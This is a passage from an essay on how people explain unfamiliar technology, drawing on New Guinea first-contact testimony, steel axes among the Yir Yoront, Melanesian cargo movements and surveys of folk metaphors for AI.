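The machine video therefore seems to have made people warier of a flaw they could see. This may not have helped them find the right answer, because Theta's contradictory responses were correct as often as its consistent ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign that a response is wrong.

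### Awe without a storyteller

The experiment shows that presentation can shape belief, but also how much people already believed. People who watched no video gave language models an average rating of 2.44 across all the capacities, and those who watched the companion video rated them only about a third of a point higher. But even the first group had already seen two years of advertisements and news stories about chatbots, and one short video is a poor test of what years of repetition can do. The ratings also measure belief that the models have minds, which is different from awe.

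Encounters with no seller would test this view better, but they are rare. Weizenbaum gave even ELIZA a woman's name and a therapist's role. The Siane ceremonies with tin lids come closer to such an encounter because, as far as the record shows, no European had encouraged them. The friar Toribio de Benavente, known as Motolinía, reported that the first villagers in Mexico to see mounted Spaniards thought horse and rider were one creature, and realized their mistake within days.

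These cases suggest that people can be astonished by what they see, and explain it incorrectly, without anyone encouraging them. Observers and sellers have more influence over what the astonishment is called and how long the story lasts. Spaniards translated *teotl* as "god", and readers were still repeating the translation centuries after the Mexica had sunk the cannon. Our accounts of the Siane and of Motolinía's villagers also come from outsiders, so New Guinea highlanders' later descriptions of their own first reactions are especially valuable.

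## What people believed at first contact and how they revised it

Some New Guinea highlanders who met Europeans in the 1930s later told interviewers what they had thought at the time. The four views predict different answers.

If people take unexplained power for magic, highlanders should have been in awe of the strangers' equipment for as long as they didn't understand how it worked. If people explain it as a mind, they should have asked who or what was acting and what it wanted. If people use things without explaining them, they should have taken the tools that worked and dropped any belief that got in the way. If observers and sellers create the mystery, awe should appear mainly in European accounts, or where Europeans staged it.

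These predictions are mostly about tools, but much of the testimony is about the people who carried them. Beliefs about the two can differ. For example, a man may think his visitor is a ghost and still recognize that the visitor's axe is a very good one.

### The Leahys in the highlands

In November 1930 two Australian gold prospectors, Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer, walked into the Goroka Valley from the east. Leahy led larger expeditions through the highlands in 1933. More than a million people lived in the interior, which Australians had thought nearly empty. The highlanders got sea shells from the coast through chains of trading partners and knew little of what lay beyond their neighbours. Gerigl Gande, a highlander quoted in Marcus Colchester's article for the World Rainforest Movement, recalled, "We thought no one existed apart from ourselves and our enemies."

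About fifty years later, two Australian film-makers tracked down Leahy's footage and spent months retracing his route, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Reckoning*. They interviewed highlanders who remembered him, first for a documentary released in 1983 and then for a book, *First Contact* (Connolly and Anderson, reprinted in 2000). The book also draws on Leahy's diaries and on interviews with the coastal men who carried his loads, according to Yee's 1993 review, also titled *First Contact*.

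The people of Seigu, in the Goroka Valley, first saw Leahy and Dwyer on 6 November 1930. Munster (1986), in *A History of Contact and Change in the Goroka Valley*, quotes a Seigu man, Gelepet-amelaho, who said that they had never seen such skin and did not know where the strangers came from. Later they decided that the strangers were probably men from the sky. On 7 November he and his clansmen passed the travellers on to the next clan, calling out, "Here come the spirits! Be prepared to welcome them." If he remembered correctly, the people of Seigu had an explanation within about a day.

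Munster found that many people in the valley believed their ancestors had come from the east and that the dead lived there, so they would have expected returning ancestors to come from that direction. Some highlanders took individual strangers for their own fathers, brothers or sons. But Gopu Ataiamelahu, from a village near Goroka, wondered whether beings from the heavens had come to kill everyone, and people agreed not to touch them. Some covered their noses with sweet-smelling leaves because they thought the strangers' odour might be deadly.

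Connolly and Anderson argue that belief in spirits gave highlanders a way to explain something they could not have expected, and so helped them come to terms with it quickly. This is close to Horton's account of how people explain what puzzles them through persons they already know about. Gelepet-amelaho mentioned the strangers' skin, not their equipment, so the spirit explanation did not depend on technology that people could not understand.

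It also raised questions that people could answer, such as whether the strangers ate, drank, slept and defecated. Kirupano Eza'e, also of Seigu, remembered people reasoning that men wrapped so neatly in cloth could have no bodily waste. The strangers used a screened latrine, so one man hid and watched where they went. He reported that the "men from heaven" had gone there to excrete, and after the party left, many men went to look. They concluded, "Their skin might be different, but their shit smells bad like ours."

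Kirupano gave no date. If he was describing the first visit, people inspected the latrine within a day or so of first seeing the strangers. According to Richard Salisbury's study, the Siane took weeks to decide that their visitors were men. The inspection showed that the strangers were not made differently, but it did not rule out that they were returned relatives, who might have had ordinary bodies. People could keep calling the strangers "men from heaven" while testing whether they were.

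Other guesses also started from what people knew. Gasowe, of Makiroka village, recalled thinking that men who covered themselves so thoroughly must be hiding an enormous penis, wound several times round the waist. Local myths described such men. Some people thought the prospectors kept their wives in their rucksacks. Anyone who saw the prospectors undress or open their rucksacks could see that these guesses were wrong.

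Trade brought closer contact, which must have made it hard to go on thinking of the Australians as spirits. Bonnemère and Lemonnier report in *A Measure of Violence* that people in other parts of Papua New Guinea took gifts of shells as a sign that the Australians were human, because they already exchanged the same shells with one another. Highlanders also sold young women to the Leahys for sex in return for shells and steel axes, according to Pat Fiske's notes on the film for Australia's National Film and Sound Archive. Quite a few children were born, and women who spoke on film remembered the men with humour.

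The prospectors sometimes encouraged awe. Dwyer took out his false teeth to scatter crowds, and Leahy shot a pig to show what guns could do and to deter thieves. These performances may have strengthened or prolonged people's beliefs, but they do not account for the Seigu explanation if it arose as early as Gelepet-amelaho remembered.

### Lanterns and gunfire

Highlanders also explained the prospectors' tools in terms of things they already knew. When they saw the lanterns at night, some thought the men from heaven had brought the moon with them, or a piece of it. The idea was reasonable, since they had seen steady light only in the sky, but it didn't show them how to light a lantern.

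Ndika Nikints said of gunfire near Mount Hagen in 1933, "We thought it was lightning that was eating people up." A crowd was shouting war cries and saying they wanted to take everything from the white men, and some people snatched tins and trade goods from the carriers. Ndika said the colonial officer Jim Taylor then "broke this thing he was carrying", and there was a crack. Three men died and one was wounded.

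The crowd had been ready to rob the strangers, so people did not revere them. After the shots everyone was terrified, as anyone who understood rifles would have been, because the bullets had torn open men's stomachs and heads. The comparison with lightning described the flash, the noise and the sudden death. Ndika also asked whether something had come down from the sky to eat them. This sounds as if he was attributing the deaths to a creature with a purpose, though a frightened man might say it without meaning it as a theory.

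Steel was easier to judge, and people who used stone axes wanted it. Once word spread that the strangers carried such wealth, many communities tried to stop them from moving on to enemy communities. They treated the strangers as a source of goods, whether or not they had decided what the strangers were.

### Gifts from the spirit world

Two years later, an Australian government patrol under Jack Hides and Jim O'Malley went up the Strickland River and through the highlands north of Lake Kutubu. It passed through the lands of six peoples who had not met Europeans before. The patrol had supplies for one month but walked for more than five, so its members soon had to trade for food with people who wanted to avoid them.

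Edward Schieffelin and Robert Crittenden edited a study of the patrol from both sides, *Like People You See in a Dream* (1991). The title comes from an elder of the Etoro, the first of the six peoples, who recalled that the strangers' clothes made them look like people in dreams, and that the Etoro thought, "these must be spirit people coming openly, in plain sight".

The patrol then offered gifts, and the more it insisted, the more alarmed the Etoro became. According to Colchester, they reasoned that anyone who accepted a gift would owe something to the giver. A debt to spirits would join the human and spirit worlds, and then the world would be unmade and everybody would die. Soon afterwards, in a confused encounter, the patrol shot and killed an Etoro man, which confirmed the Etoro's belief that the strangers were spirits.

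The Etoro would have objected to a sweet potato for the same reason, since their reasoning did not depend on how a gift worked. Like other New Guineans, they believed that a gift creates a relationship. Where strangers gave familiar shells, other groups could infer that the givers were human, but the Etoro had already decided that the givers were spirits, so they considered the gifts dangerous.

Further along the trail, the patrol ignored signs warning it to keep out and pressed beads on an old woman. Her people were hiding in the forest, afraid that the world would collapse back to its beginning. When they returned to their huts, they found cloth, axes and machetes hanging from the rafters and did not dare touch them. A visitor from a nearby village asked why they did not take the things down. They answered that these might come from the Origin Time.

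These people had the same kind of tool that the Siane readily adopted, but they left the axes hanging. Practical adaptation begins with trying the tool, and people won't try it if they think doing so might end the world. But the visitor seems to have seen no obvious danger, so even neighbours could disagree. Colchester does not record how long the axes stayed there.

Later the patrol fought the Wola in a narrow pass, killing or wounding more than fourteen of them. Police then went to get food from a house where women and children were hiding, shot the pigs, and fired inside. Tensgay, whom they wounded there, remembered feeling terror and dizziness but thinking nothing. People who are asked what they believed at such a moment may give an answer they worked out afterwards.

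The Etoro tried to keep away, the people further on left the goods alone, and the Wola fought. Differences in belief may explain some of this, but the patrol was also hungrier and more violent when it met the Wola than when it met the Etoro. According to the bookseller Mighty Ape's description of the book, the patrol's members were starving and had dysentery, people refused to barter, and more than 50 Papuans died in all.

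### Guns as sorcery

The cases so far concern the first hours or days of contact. The Mekeo and their neighbours the Roro, on the Papuan coast northwest of Port Moresby, dealt with armed Europeans for decades, and some Mekeo and Roro came to own guns. Mosko argues in *Black Powder, White Magic* that they understood these guns as a form of sorcery.

In Mekeo thought, nobody died of natural causes. Killing someone, whether by illness, snakebite or spear, required charms, spells and medicines that made spirits help. By this reasoning, a European who could kill with a gun must also have had secret knowledge. Mosko argues that villagers had a different idea of force from Europeans, whereas other scholars had assumed that villagers saw guns much as Europeans did, as superior force.

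The Italian naturalist Luigi d'Albertis tried to look like a sorcerer. He lived near the Roro for eight months in 1875 with a large collection of guns, and shot birds or exploded dynamite almost daily. When some men threatened him, he set off gunpowder he had secretly scattered on the ground. A thunderstorm followed, and he smiled at each clap as if he had caused it. He also let a pet python crawl over him in front of people who thought only sorcerers handled snakes. In his memoirs he advised other travellers to "act upon their superstitious fears".

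Epidemics of measles and pneumonia struck the region during d'Albertis's stay. Villagers blamed Europeans, as did later generations. They were right that Europeans had brought the diseases but wrong about how. People tried to recruit d'Albertis against their enemies, asked him to cure them, and plotted to kill him, as they might have done with a powerful sorcerer of their own.

When thieves took d'Albertis's supplies, they left only the guns, ammunition and explosives. Mosko thinks they were afraid to handle another sorcerer's equipment. That may be so, but people could fear guns without holding Mekeo beliefs about sorcery. D'Albertis had tried to teach his own men to shoot, and most of them were too frightened, though they came mainly from other islands.

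In 1898 the colonial magistrate C. A. W. Monckton used similar tricks. Sorcerers were climbing into his station at night and leaving poisonous snakes. He gave his guards cartridges with smaller shot, which hit a wider area, and told them he had charmed the ammunition so that they could not miss a true sorcerer. They hit the next two intruders. To stop people drinking from stagnant pools during a dysentery epidemic, he coloured the water red with a harmless chemical, announced that it was poison, and performed mock spells over it. Villagers agreed to fetch water from further away. They may have believed in his magic, or they may have avoided the pools only because an official said he had poisoned them.

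Monckton is an unreliable witness, and some historians dismiss his stories. Nancy Lutton, who checked his books, thought the incidents were probably real but that he exaggerated his own part and misread Papuans' motives. Mosko reinterprets those motives using what Mekeo people have told him since 1974. This is a risky way to recover the beliefs of 1875, especially since Mosko argues that epidemics and colonial rule made sorcerers much more powerful.

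Beliefs about the Europeans developed differently from beliefs about their guns. In the 1970s, Mekeo said that their ancestors had at first taken Europeans for shape-changing bush spirits. A few months after d'Albertis left, Roro men killed two English botanists, apparently in a dispute over payment for feathers. Several writers have suggested that these deaths showed people that Europeans were human. But if some Roro had planned to kill d'Albertis, they must have suspected this already.

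The idea that shooting needs ritual knowledge lasted much longer. The colonial government eventually issued shotguns to some villagers, and expert hunters in North Mekeo still combine aim with spells and medicines when they shoot pigs and cassowaries. Hunting is uncertain even with a good gun, so they use magic alongside practical skill, as Malinowski's canoe builders did. The spells take little effort, and nothing in the hunt shows that they are useless, because a hunter can blame a miss on a badly performed spell.

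Such beliefs can form after people have encountered Western technology. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Technology and Magic in the Ghost Dance* examines three movements that resisted foreign conquest, in North America, China and East Africa. Most of their protective magic was improvised and drew on earlier encounters with European science and technology. Europeans who called themselves rationalists also practised magic.

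### The Ankave

The Ankave, who numbered fewer than 1,000 in three remote valleys, met their first known patrol in December 1937. The next patrols to enter their land came in 1951 and 1965. Bonnemère and Lemonnier, who have worked among them since the 1980s, heard several ideas about the first white men. Some people had taken them for the returning dead, because mourners rubbed corpses with pale clay. Others said the men looked like bush spirits and not at all like the recent dead. People also called them simply "strangers" or "people from elsewhere".

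Whatever they thought the strangers were, Ankave men stole a machete from the 1937 patrol and an axe or knives in 1951. In 1965 an officer had the Ankave clear trees for an airdrop. A plane circled and dropped bags that burst on the ground, and people gathered up the small cowrie shells and beads inside. Somebody hid a whole bag under leaves. Younger people said that some had thought the first plane was an eagle, and that an old man had tried to shoot it. Otherwise, the witnesses Bonnemère and Lemonnier quote said little about what a plane was. They remembered the shells, which they used as money until Australian currency replaced them.

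The Ankave had little interest in much else that came from outside. In 2002 they were still breaking coffee beans with stones or their teeth, whereas the Baruya, a related people, had shelling machines by 1978. They kept up male initiations, food taboos and rites to drive away ghosts, and Christianity had not caught on. Bonnemère and Lemonnier say this was because the Ankave had satisfying answers of their own, they lived far from roads and markets, and their early meetings with patrols had been violent.

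Lack of interest is hard to separate from lack of opportunity. The valley where the anthropologists worked had no school, shop or clinic for people to use or reject. But its people were building an airstrip in the hope of getting a health service and a teacher. They chose what they wanted from outside, as the Siane did with steel.

The Ankave kept running away from white men until about 1972. Their fear was a sensible response to patrols that had shot people, burned houses, killed pigs and raped women. One patrol officer admitted in 1970 that earlier mistreatment partly explained their wariness. By then many Ankave had learned to recognise a patrol and knew what it might do.

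They were much quicker to find a use for the police, having worked out what officers would do if asked. In the early 1970s people in one valley called in the police to arrest a murderer, where they would once have used bows and arrows. Around 1978, men from a second valley brought police to attack the first, and people from the first valley soon used police from another station to take revenge.

They did not revise their beliefs about illness in the same way. When more than twenty adults died suddenly, probably of influenza, people suspected sorcerers from the next valley, much as the Siane had blamed sorcery for dysentery.

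### Memories and patrol reports

Nearly all of these witnesses spoke decades after the events. Munster, who interviewed 94 New Guineans and Europeans for his history, warns that stories become smoother with repetition, that emotion affects what people remember, and that some highland elders perform their life stories as heroic tales. Most of his New Guinean informants spoke through interpreters. He trusts a story more when other witnesses or written records support it.

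The belief that the explorers were supernatural beings turns up among peoples far apart who told different researchers about different expeditions, so neither the film-makers nor a single storyteller can have invented it. The latrine story is also convincing because it flatters nobody. Some highlanders may still have exaggerated their early mistakes, since they told the film-makers their stories with some amusement and foolish mistakes make a better story. Such stories also appeal to Western audiences. Schieffelin (1995), in *Early Contact as Drama and Manipulation in the Southern Highlands*, notes the romantic appeal of intrepid explorers whom tribes took for supernatural beings.

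Leahy's film gives some independent support, since it recorded highlanders' first encounters with guns, gramophones and tin cans as they happened. It shows their faces and movements but not their reasons. *Watching first contact* points out that the prospectors were also acting the part of explorers for their own cameras.

The Ankave evidence comes from very few people. Only half a dozen witnesses to the 1937 patrol were still alive when the anthropologists began asking about it, and three of them talked. One old woman said a white man had killed Toatto Ngudze over a stolen knife, but a few days later she said a local man had killed him over adultery. She may have misremembered, or become uneasy about telling a white visitor. Another witness warned a friend not to speak of an attack on the patrol because "the whites could take revenge".

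By 2002, young people in the valley knew that the visitors had brought shells from the sky, but they didn't know about the killings. Historians who first arrived then would have heard only about the visitors' generosity.

Bonnemère and Lemonnier found that patrol reports played down violence. Ankave witnesses to the 1951 patrol said that someone stole an axe and that the officer tied up a local man. The officer's report mentions the theft but not the captive. According to a 1967 report, a gardener shot a carrier out of fear, but the Ankave said the carrier had earlier raped the gardener's wife. If the Ankave are right, the patrol mistook revenge for the panic of someone who had never met outsiders.

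*Oceanic Encounters*, the collection in which the Mekeo and Ankave studies appeared, warns that people may have imagined one another or heard reports before they physically meet, so the idea of a first meeting can mislead. In 1970 about fifty Ankave adults told a patrol officer that they had never seen a European up close, but all the men and about half the women had watched earlier patrols from hiding.

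## What followed over decades: steel axes and cargo movements

In the first days of contact, people had to explain a few strangers and what they carried. Over the following decades foreign goods kept arriving, and most people who used them never saw anyone make them. A people's view of the world might collapse under the effect of these goods. People might instead fit the goods into that view, or start new movements to explain the goods and get more of them. In northern Australia, one anthropologist predicted the first outcome, and another went there a generation later to see whether it had happened.

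### Who owned the stone axes

The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked from 1933 to 1935 among the Yir Yoront and their neighbours, who hunted, fished and gathered on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula in Queensland. Sharp's *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (1952) begins with the stone axes they used before steel ones arrived.

A man could find the wood, bark and gum for an axe near his camp, but the flat coastal country had no suitable stone. Axe heads came from quarries 400 miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners, and spears tipped with stingray barbs travelled the other way. A Yir Yoront man gave a dozen spears for one axe head. A hundred and fifty miles further south, a single spear could buy one, so men in the middle of the chain profited just by passing goods on.

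Only adult men made and owned axes. Women used them more than men did, mainly to cut firewood, but a woman had to borrow one from her husband, or from her older brother or father if her husband wasn't nearby or she had none. She would say "your axe" or "his axe", never "my axe". Boys and young men also borrowed from older relatives. Sharp thought this borrowing kept reminding people that men ranked above women and the old above the young.

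The stone axe also had a place in Yir Yoront religion. Each clan had its totems, which were animals, objects and activities that myths linked to the clan's ancestors. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, and only men of that clan could display it in ceremonies. The Yir Yoront believed that the present world was, and should be, a copy of the ancestors' world.

This belief could keep out even technology that people understood. The Yir Yoront crossed rivers and inlets by clinging to a floating log, among crocodiles and sharks. They knew that people 45 miles to the north had bark canoes, and that the materials for a canoe grew in their own country. But they told Sharp that they had no canoes because their ancestors had had none. Yet they eagerly took up steel axes, though they had no idea how to make steel. Perhaps these were easier to accept because their ancestors had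 had axes.

### Axes from the mission

Anglican missionaries settled about three days' walk south of the Yir Yoront in 1915. Hoping to raise living standards, they sold steel axes, paid for work with them, and gave them away at Christmas parties to women and boys as well as men. According to Sharp, the Yir Yoront used steel axes for little more than they had used stone ones, and slept in any time they saved. Sharp gives no measurements. Salisbury, who did measure, found that the Siane used the time for ceremonies and fighting.

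Steel axes had more effect on people's relations with one another. A woman who got an axe from the mission called it "my" axe. An old man who distrusted the missionaries might own only a stone axe and have to ask his wife or son for a steel one. Trading partners mattered less, so the big dry-season gatherings where they met became less exciting. Some men prostituted their wives to near strangers in return for axes.

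None of these effects depended on anyone failing to understand steel. If the missionaries had handed out stone axes just as freely, women and boys would have gained the same independence.

Sharp also thought the steel axe confused people's beliefs. Ghosts, which the Yir Yoront imagined as white, were totems of the Corpse clan, so people assigned white men and their goods to that clan too. But axes belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, and no myth explained where steel ones came from. Sharp doubted that anyone could make up a myth to settle the matter. He wrote that people had begun to suspect their origin myths were wrong, and that the steel axe was undermining their entire cultural system.

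He predicted that the Yir Yoront would lose their belief in the totemic past and become anxious, then aggressive or apathetic. He thought a perceptive missionary could then help them build a new religion. He had already seen apathy among Aboriginal people around cattle stations and towns further south. At the mission, old men were stealing his toothpaste to use in magic against the staff and some of the younger men.

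The people further south are poor evidence that foreign goods destroy beliefs, because settlers had also taken over their country. Even among the Yir Yoront, Sharp recorded, cattlemen had shot people and abducted others to work for them. He admitted that he could not separate the effects of the axe from those of the other changes.

### Edward River in 1968

John Taylor read Sharp's article as a student and decided to find out what had happened next. In 1968 he went to Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that Anglicans had founded thirty years earlier. Many of the Yir Yoront had moved to another settlement, so he mostly studied neighbouring peoples Sharp had also worked with. Taylor's *Goods and Gods* argues that Sharp meant his prediction to apply to them too.

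The church's records seemed to support Sharp's account. By 1962 the chaplains had counted 4,824 communions, about 30 a year for each confirmed Christian, and by 1967 they had baptised some 270 people. But when Taylor arrived, soon after the state government had taken over the settlement, few people still went to church. Adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and he could map the totemic sites and match some of them to Sharp's maps. Women still had to borrow axes from the men, who owned them.

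The people of Edward River had held their last initiation in 1946, and they no longer performed rites to increase the supply of animals and plants, since most of their food came from the store. They had also invented a ceremony, the "house opening". Families used to abandon a house when someone died in it, but they could not do this with the government-built prefabricated houses. Instead, they began to hold house openings, with feasting and dances from old initiation ceremonies and from the Torres Strait Islands, after which another family could move in.

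They had also added white people to their myths. In a story Taylor recorded in 1969, the Old People go east to learn from God how to live like whites. They find letters and pencils too hard, so they give back the books and the guns, and God tells them to keep their spears. In another, two brothers set fire to a grass shelter full of sleeping people. Those who jump out first, unburnt, become white people, and those who are badly burnt become other Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders. Taylor thinks someone added the part about races to an older myth, because the rest makes sense without it. Many people identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a being in their own mythology who lived in the sky and came down by a magical rope.

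Sharp had doubted that anyone could make up such myths in time. Taylor traces Sharp's mistake to a list of more than 220 totems, including sores, shame and the intellect, that belonged to one clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had owned as many, there would have been about 5,000 totems covering nearly everything in the world, and anything new would have needed a place among them. Taylor never found lists that long. He thinks that totems were labels for events in the myths that gave each clan its right to its land, and that a clan could keep that right without a myth about steel.

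Taylor did not ask the clan on Sharp's list for its totems again, so he could not tell whether the clan had always been unusual or people had forgotten most of its totems. If they had forgotten, more was lost than he acknowledges. Although people's beliefs had survived, by 1988 Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, neglected children, and fights that fairly often ended in a death.

### "We don't have the story"

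In English, the people of Edward River called their totems and the myths behind them "stories". When Taylor asked where the story place for the feral pig was, a man said there was none on the reserve. He added, "There must be one somewhere", and said it probably belonged to a white man. When drinking caused trouble, people scolded one another by saying, "We don't have the story for that thing." They said they did not yet know how to use alcohol.

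In 1971 a friend from Edward River visited Taylor in Brisbane. It was the man's first trip in a jet and his first sight of a large city. He asked whether men had made the tall buildings, because he thought they must be "from story". Taylor said that men had, and showed him one under construction, but the man began to doubt this again as the buildings got bigger. Then they drove over a huge steel bridge, and he asked its name. Taylor told him it was the Story Bridge, without thinking how this would sound. The city had named it after J. D. Story, a prominent Queenslander. "It must have grown up like a mangrove, I reckon," said the visitor, and he looked at the rest of Brisbane without puzzlement.

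Taylor's answer misled the visitor only because of a coincidence of names. Still, the visitor had suggested a story before he heard the name, and he stopped asking questions once he had a story. Taylor (1984), in *Of acts and axes*, calls this his most telling evidence that people thought Europeans had the stories for European things, and admits that he has little other evidence.

The idea makes sense in a place where nobody knew every story. Each clan owned its own stories, and neighbouring peoples had theirs, so people were used to things whose explanation belonged to somebody else. They could treat Europeans as one more group with its own stories.

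They took a similar view of medicine. At Edward River people blamed most illness on sorcery or a broken taboo, but according to Taylor they could imagine that illness had other causes among other peoples. They valued the clinic's drugs because the drugs worked, and stopped taking them when they felt better. With antibiotics this was too soon, because the drugs usually brought relief in two or three days but needed five to seven to clear an infection.

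Weber's streetcar passenger also assumes that someone has the explanation, but he thinks he could learn it whenever he liked. People at Edward River thought the explanation belonged to particular people. Either belief lets people live calmly among things they cannot explain, and either can be partly right. Engineers did know how the bridge stood up, though what they knew was not a myth. Believing that others have the explanation is less useful when they know no more than anyone else. White Australians, for example, had been drinking for generations but had no story that stopped alcohol from ruining people.

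### Three cargo movements

The people of Edward River seem to have accepted that Europeans owned the stories for their goods, while people in parts of Melanesia suspected that the goods were rightfully their own.

The movements that outsiders called "cargo cults" took their name from *kago*, the word for goods or supplies in the region's pidgin languages. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) describes a common belief that ancestral spirits, who governed fertility and natural forces, must also have a part in making manufactured goods. People thought that a clever ancestor might have sailed to America, Europe or Australia and learned the secret there, or that the ancestors might be sending goods to their descendants and Europeans were intercepting them. One survey counted 185 movements, and they differed a great deal.

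From about 1919, people around Vailala, on the Papuan Gulf, predicted that the dead would return on ghost steamships loaded with goods. They gave up male initiation and destroyed its sacred objects. They marched, drilled, danced ecstatically, and sat at tables decorated with flowers as if at an Australian tea party. The government anthropologist, F. E. Williams, investigated in 1922 and adopted the name officials were already using, "Vailala Madness".

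On Tanna, an island in what is now Vanuatu, a shadowy figure called John Frum appeared in the late 1930s. He told people to return to their original lands and take up dancing and kava again. Presbyterian missionaries had tried to ban kava, a mildly psychoactive drink through which men communed with their ancestors. John Frum also foretold help from America, and in 1942 American forces landed in the islands. Followers marched and drilled, and in 1957 they raised two red flags kept from American ammunition dumps. The cargo their leaders spoke of was at first goods and money, later local autonomy, and then development projects.

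Yali came from the Rai Coast of New Guinea and served with the Australian forces during the Second World War. He went home to promote economic development through cooperation, and won followers along the coast. A ritual developed in which Yali had sex with women known as "flower girls" and followers put the sexual fluids in a decorated bottle, hoping the ancestors would make money appear in it. Authorities jailed Yali, as they did leaders of the John Frum movement. He later ran for the colonial House of Assembly and lost, but his son won several elections to the national parliament.

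### Why people joined

Some early observers thought people simply wanted European goods and misunderstood how to produce and obtain them. The anthropologist Lucy Mair wrote in 1948 that "hopeless envy" of Europeans' standard of living drove the movements. On this view, schooling in hard work and modern manufacture would correct the misunderstanding. The followers of Mambu, another New Guinea prophet, fit this account well. They stopped tending their crops and built sheds near cemeteries for the tinned food, axes and cloth they expected the ancestors to send.

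Envy is a less convincing explanation on Tanna, where leaders urged people to spend all their money quickly or throw it into the sea. Prophets in several movements promised new money to replace the colonial kind. Lindstrom links this promise to a hope that, once every believer had money, people would be free of the debts created by Melanesian systems of exchange.

Other anthropologists looked for the cause in Melanesian culture. Peter Lawrence, who traced the movements around Madang from 1871 to 1950, began his history with local ideas of how the cosmos worked. People there assumed that producing anything took both human effort and help from spirits, much as Trobriand gardeners both weeded and recited spells, so asking the ancestors for axes was ordinary. Wealth also brought prestige, and villagers were used to following "big men", so a prophet could step into a familiar role. But these ideas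 were common across Melanesia, so they cannot explain why a movement began in one place and not another. A few writers went much further and attributed the movements to paranoia or schizophrenia.

A third group saw the movements as a protest against colonial rule. Jean Guiart, who studied Tanna, called them "forerunners of Melanesian nationalism". Peter Worsley pointed out that they united villages that had been hostile to one another. Kenelm Burridge, who worked near Madang, thought people wanted above all to become new men, because Australians treated them as animals or children.

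In 1974 Lee Sackett argued that movements arose between the remotest villages and the colonial centres, where officials interfered in people's lives but goods and knowledge stayed out of reach. Remote villages, he thought, had little reason to resent a government they hardly saw, and people near the centres could get both goods and knowledge. His explanation helps to choose between these accounts, because the remotest villages should have had the most movements if ignorance of manufacturing were enough to cause them. If he was right, not knowing where goods came from led to a movement only when people also had a grievance. Their ideas about spirits then shaped what they did about it.

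Few new movements have appeared since most of Melanesia became independent in the 1970s. This fits the protest theory, but by then people also lived closer to sources of goods and knowledge, so it does not rule out the other theories.

### The dispute over the term

The phrase "cargo cult" first appeared in print in November 1945, in a letter from Norris Mervyn Bird, a long-time resident of the colony, to the magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly*. Bird feared that Christian teaching about equality would unsettle New Guineans, whom he thought naturally prone to such cults. Anthropologists adopted the phrase within a few years and also applied it to earlier movements such as Vailala.

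Lindstrom explains why most anthropologists have since dropped the term "cargo cult". "Cargo" suggests that people wanted only manufactured goods, and "cult" insults their beliefs. The label also leads observers to look for similarities between movements that may have had little in common. It can do political harm too. Writers who apply it to the movements against Indonesian rule in West Papua make a struggle for independence sound like a delusion. In *Cargo Cult* (1993), Lindstrom adds that leaders of more than one movement have felt obliged to deny being cargo cultists.

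Lindstrom thinks outsiders project their own longings, which no purchase can satisfy, onto Melanesians, and so enjoy hearing about islanders who wait for ships that never come. This may well explain why the stories spread so widely, but it cannot explain why people on the Papuan Gulf destroyed their sacred objects.

The anthropologist Ton Otto defended the term "cargo cult" in 2009, as did Marc Tabani in 2013. Holger Jebens had argued in 2004 that the reality behind it is varied and confusing, but does not exist "in the minds of Western observers alone". People in many places did expect ancestors to send goods, and scholars who want to compare these cases need a name for them. With "cargo movement", they can do so without calling anyone a cultist, though the name still emphasizes the goods.

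### The planes that don't land

Outside anthropology, the phrase "cargo cult" has become a metaphor for copying the form of something without understanding how it works. The physicist Richard Feynman popularized it among scientists in a 1974 speech at the California Institute of Technology. He said that "cargo cult science" follows all the outward forms of research but lacks something essential, "because the planes don't land". Programmers use "cargo cult programming" to mean including code that serves no purpose. In *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*, Lindstrom (2013) collects many other things the phrase has been applied to, including American presidential candidates and theories about baseball pitchers.

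Some Melanesian cargo movements began before the wartime planes came, although the story usually told with the cargo cult metaphor is that the rituals began when the planes stopped coming. The Vailala movement began two decades before the Pacific war, and its followers were waiting for steamships. On Tanna, John Frum appeared before the Americans did, and when they arrived, people had good reason to think he had been right.

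The movements also did more than imitate. John Frum told people to go back to customs that the missionaries had tried to suppress. Marching and flags were copied, but they also got people from scattered villages to act together. On the island of Manus, Paliau Maloat's movement called on villages to pool their gardens and fishing grounds, and in 1968 voters elected him to the colony's parliament. Some of his younger followers had earlier destroyed their property because they expected ships and planes full of goods, which never came.

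Copying without understanding often works, although people who use the metaphor also blame it for failure. The students in Lille built faster wheels that way, and Tukanoan women make bitter manioc safe to eat, because people have kept the versions that worked. Followers of a cargo movement could see that no ship had come, but their leaders blamed quarrels and disorder among the believers, much as the Azande blamed witchcraft when the poison oracle was wrong. People can also make excuses for the failures of a technique they understand well.

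## How people explain AI systems, and whether they mean it literally

Some Melanesians suspected Europeans of intercepting goods that the ancestors had sent. Some Facebook users similarly suspected their friends when posts went missing. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 people about the News Feed, Facebook's list of friends' posts. An algorithm chose which posts appeared, but 25 of the 40 did not know it existed. When a friend's posts stopped appearing, some concluded that the friend was hiding them or that the two were not close after all.

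A year later, Eslami and colleagues described ten folk theories of the feed, including the theory that Facebook shows people more posts from friends whose posts they often like. A user can test this by liking a friend's posts for a week and watching what appears. Folk theories of chatbots cover a wider range of behaviour, because chatbots talk, make mistakes and sometimes describe themselves.

### Metaphors for AI

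Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, who completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words. The researchers discarded answers that a chatbot might have written, which left 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were a tool, a brain and a search engine, each with about a tenth of the answers.

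Cheng and colleagues did not sort the metaphors into magic, minds and machines, but their counts allow a rough division.

| What people compared AI to | Dominant metaphors | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A machine or a store of information | Tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror | 35% |
| A person or a mind | Brain, assistant, child, teacher, friend, thief | 28% |
| A robot | Robot | 8% |
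| Something magical or divine | Genie, god, figure from folklore | 6% |
| Something else | Future shaper, synthesizer, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm | 14% |
| No dominant metaphor | | 10% |

Only about one in 16 answers involved magic or a god, and many of these described what AI could do without suggesting where its power came from. One participant compared AI to a fairy godmother, "there to help you with whatever you need". Answers that mentioned robots are hard to classify, because some people meant a machine without feelings and others were thinking of the Terminator.

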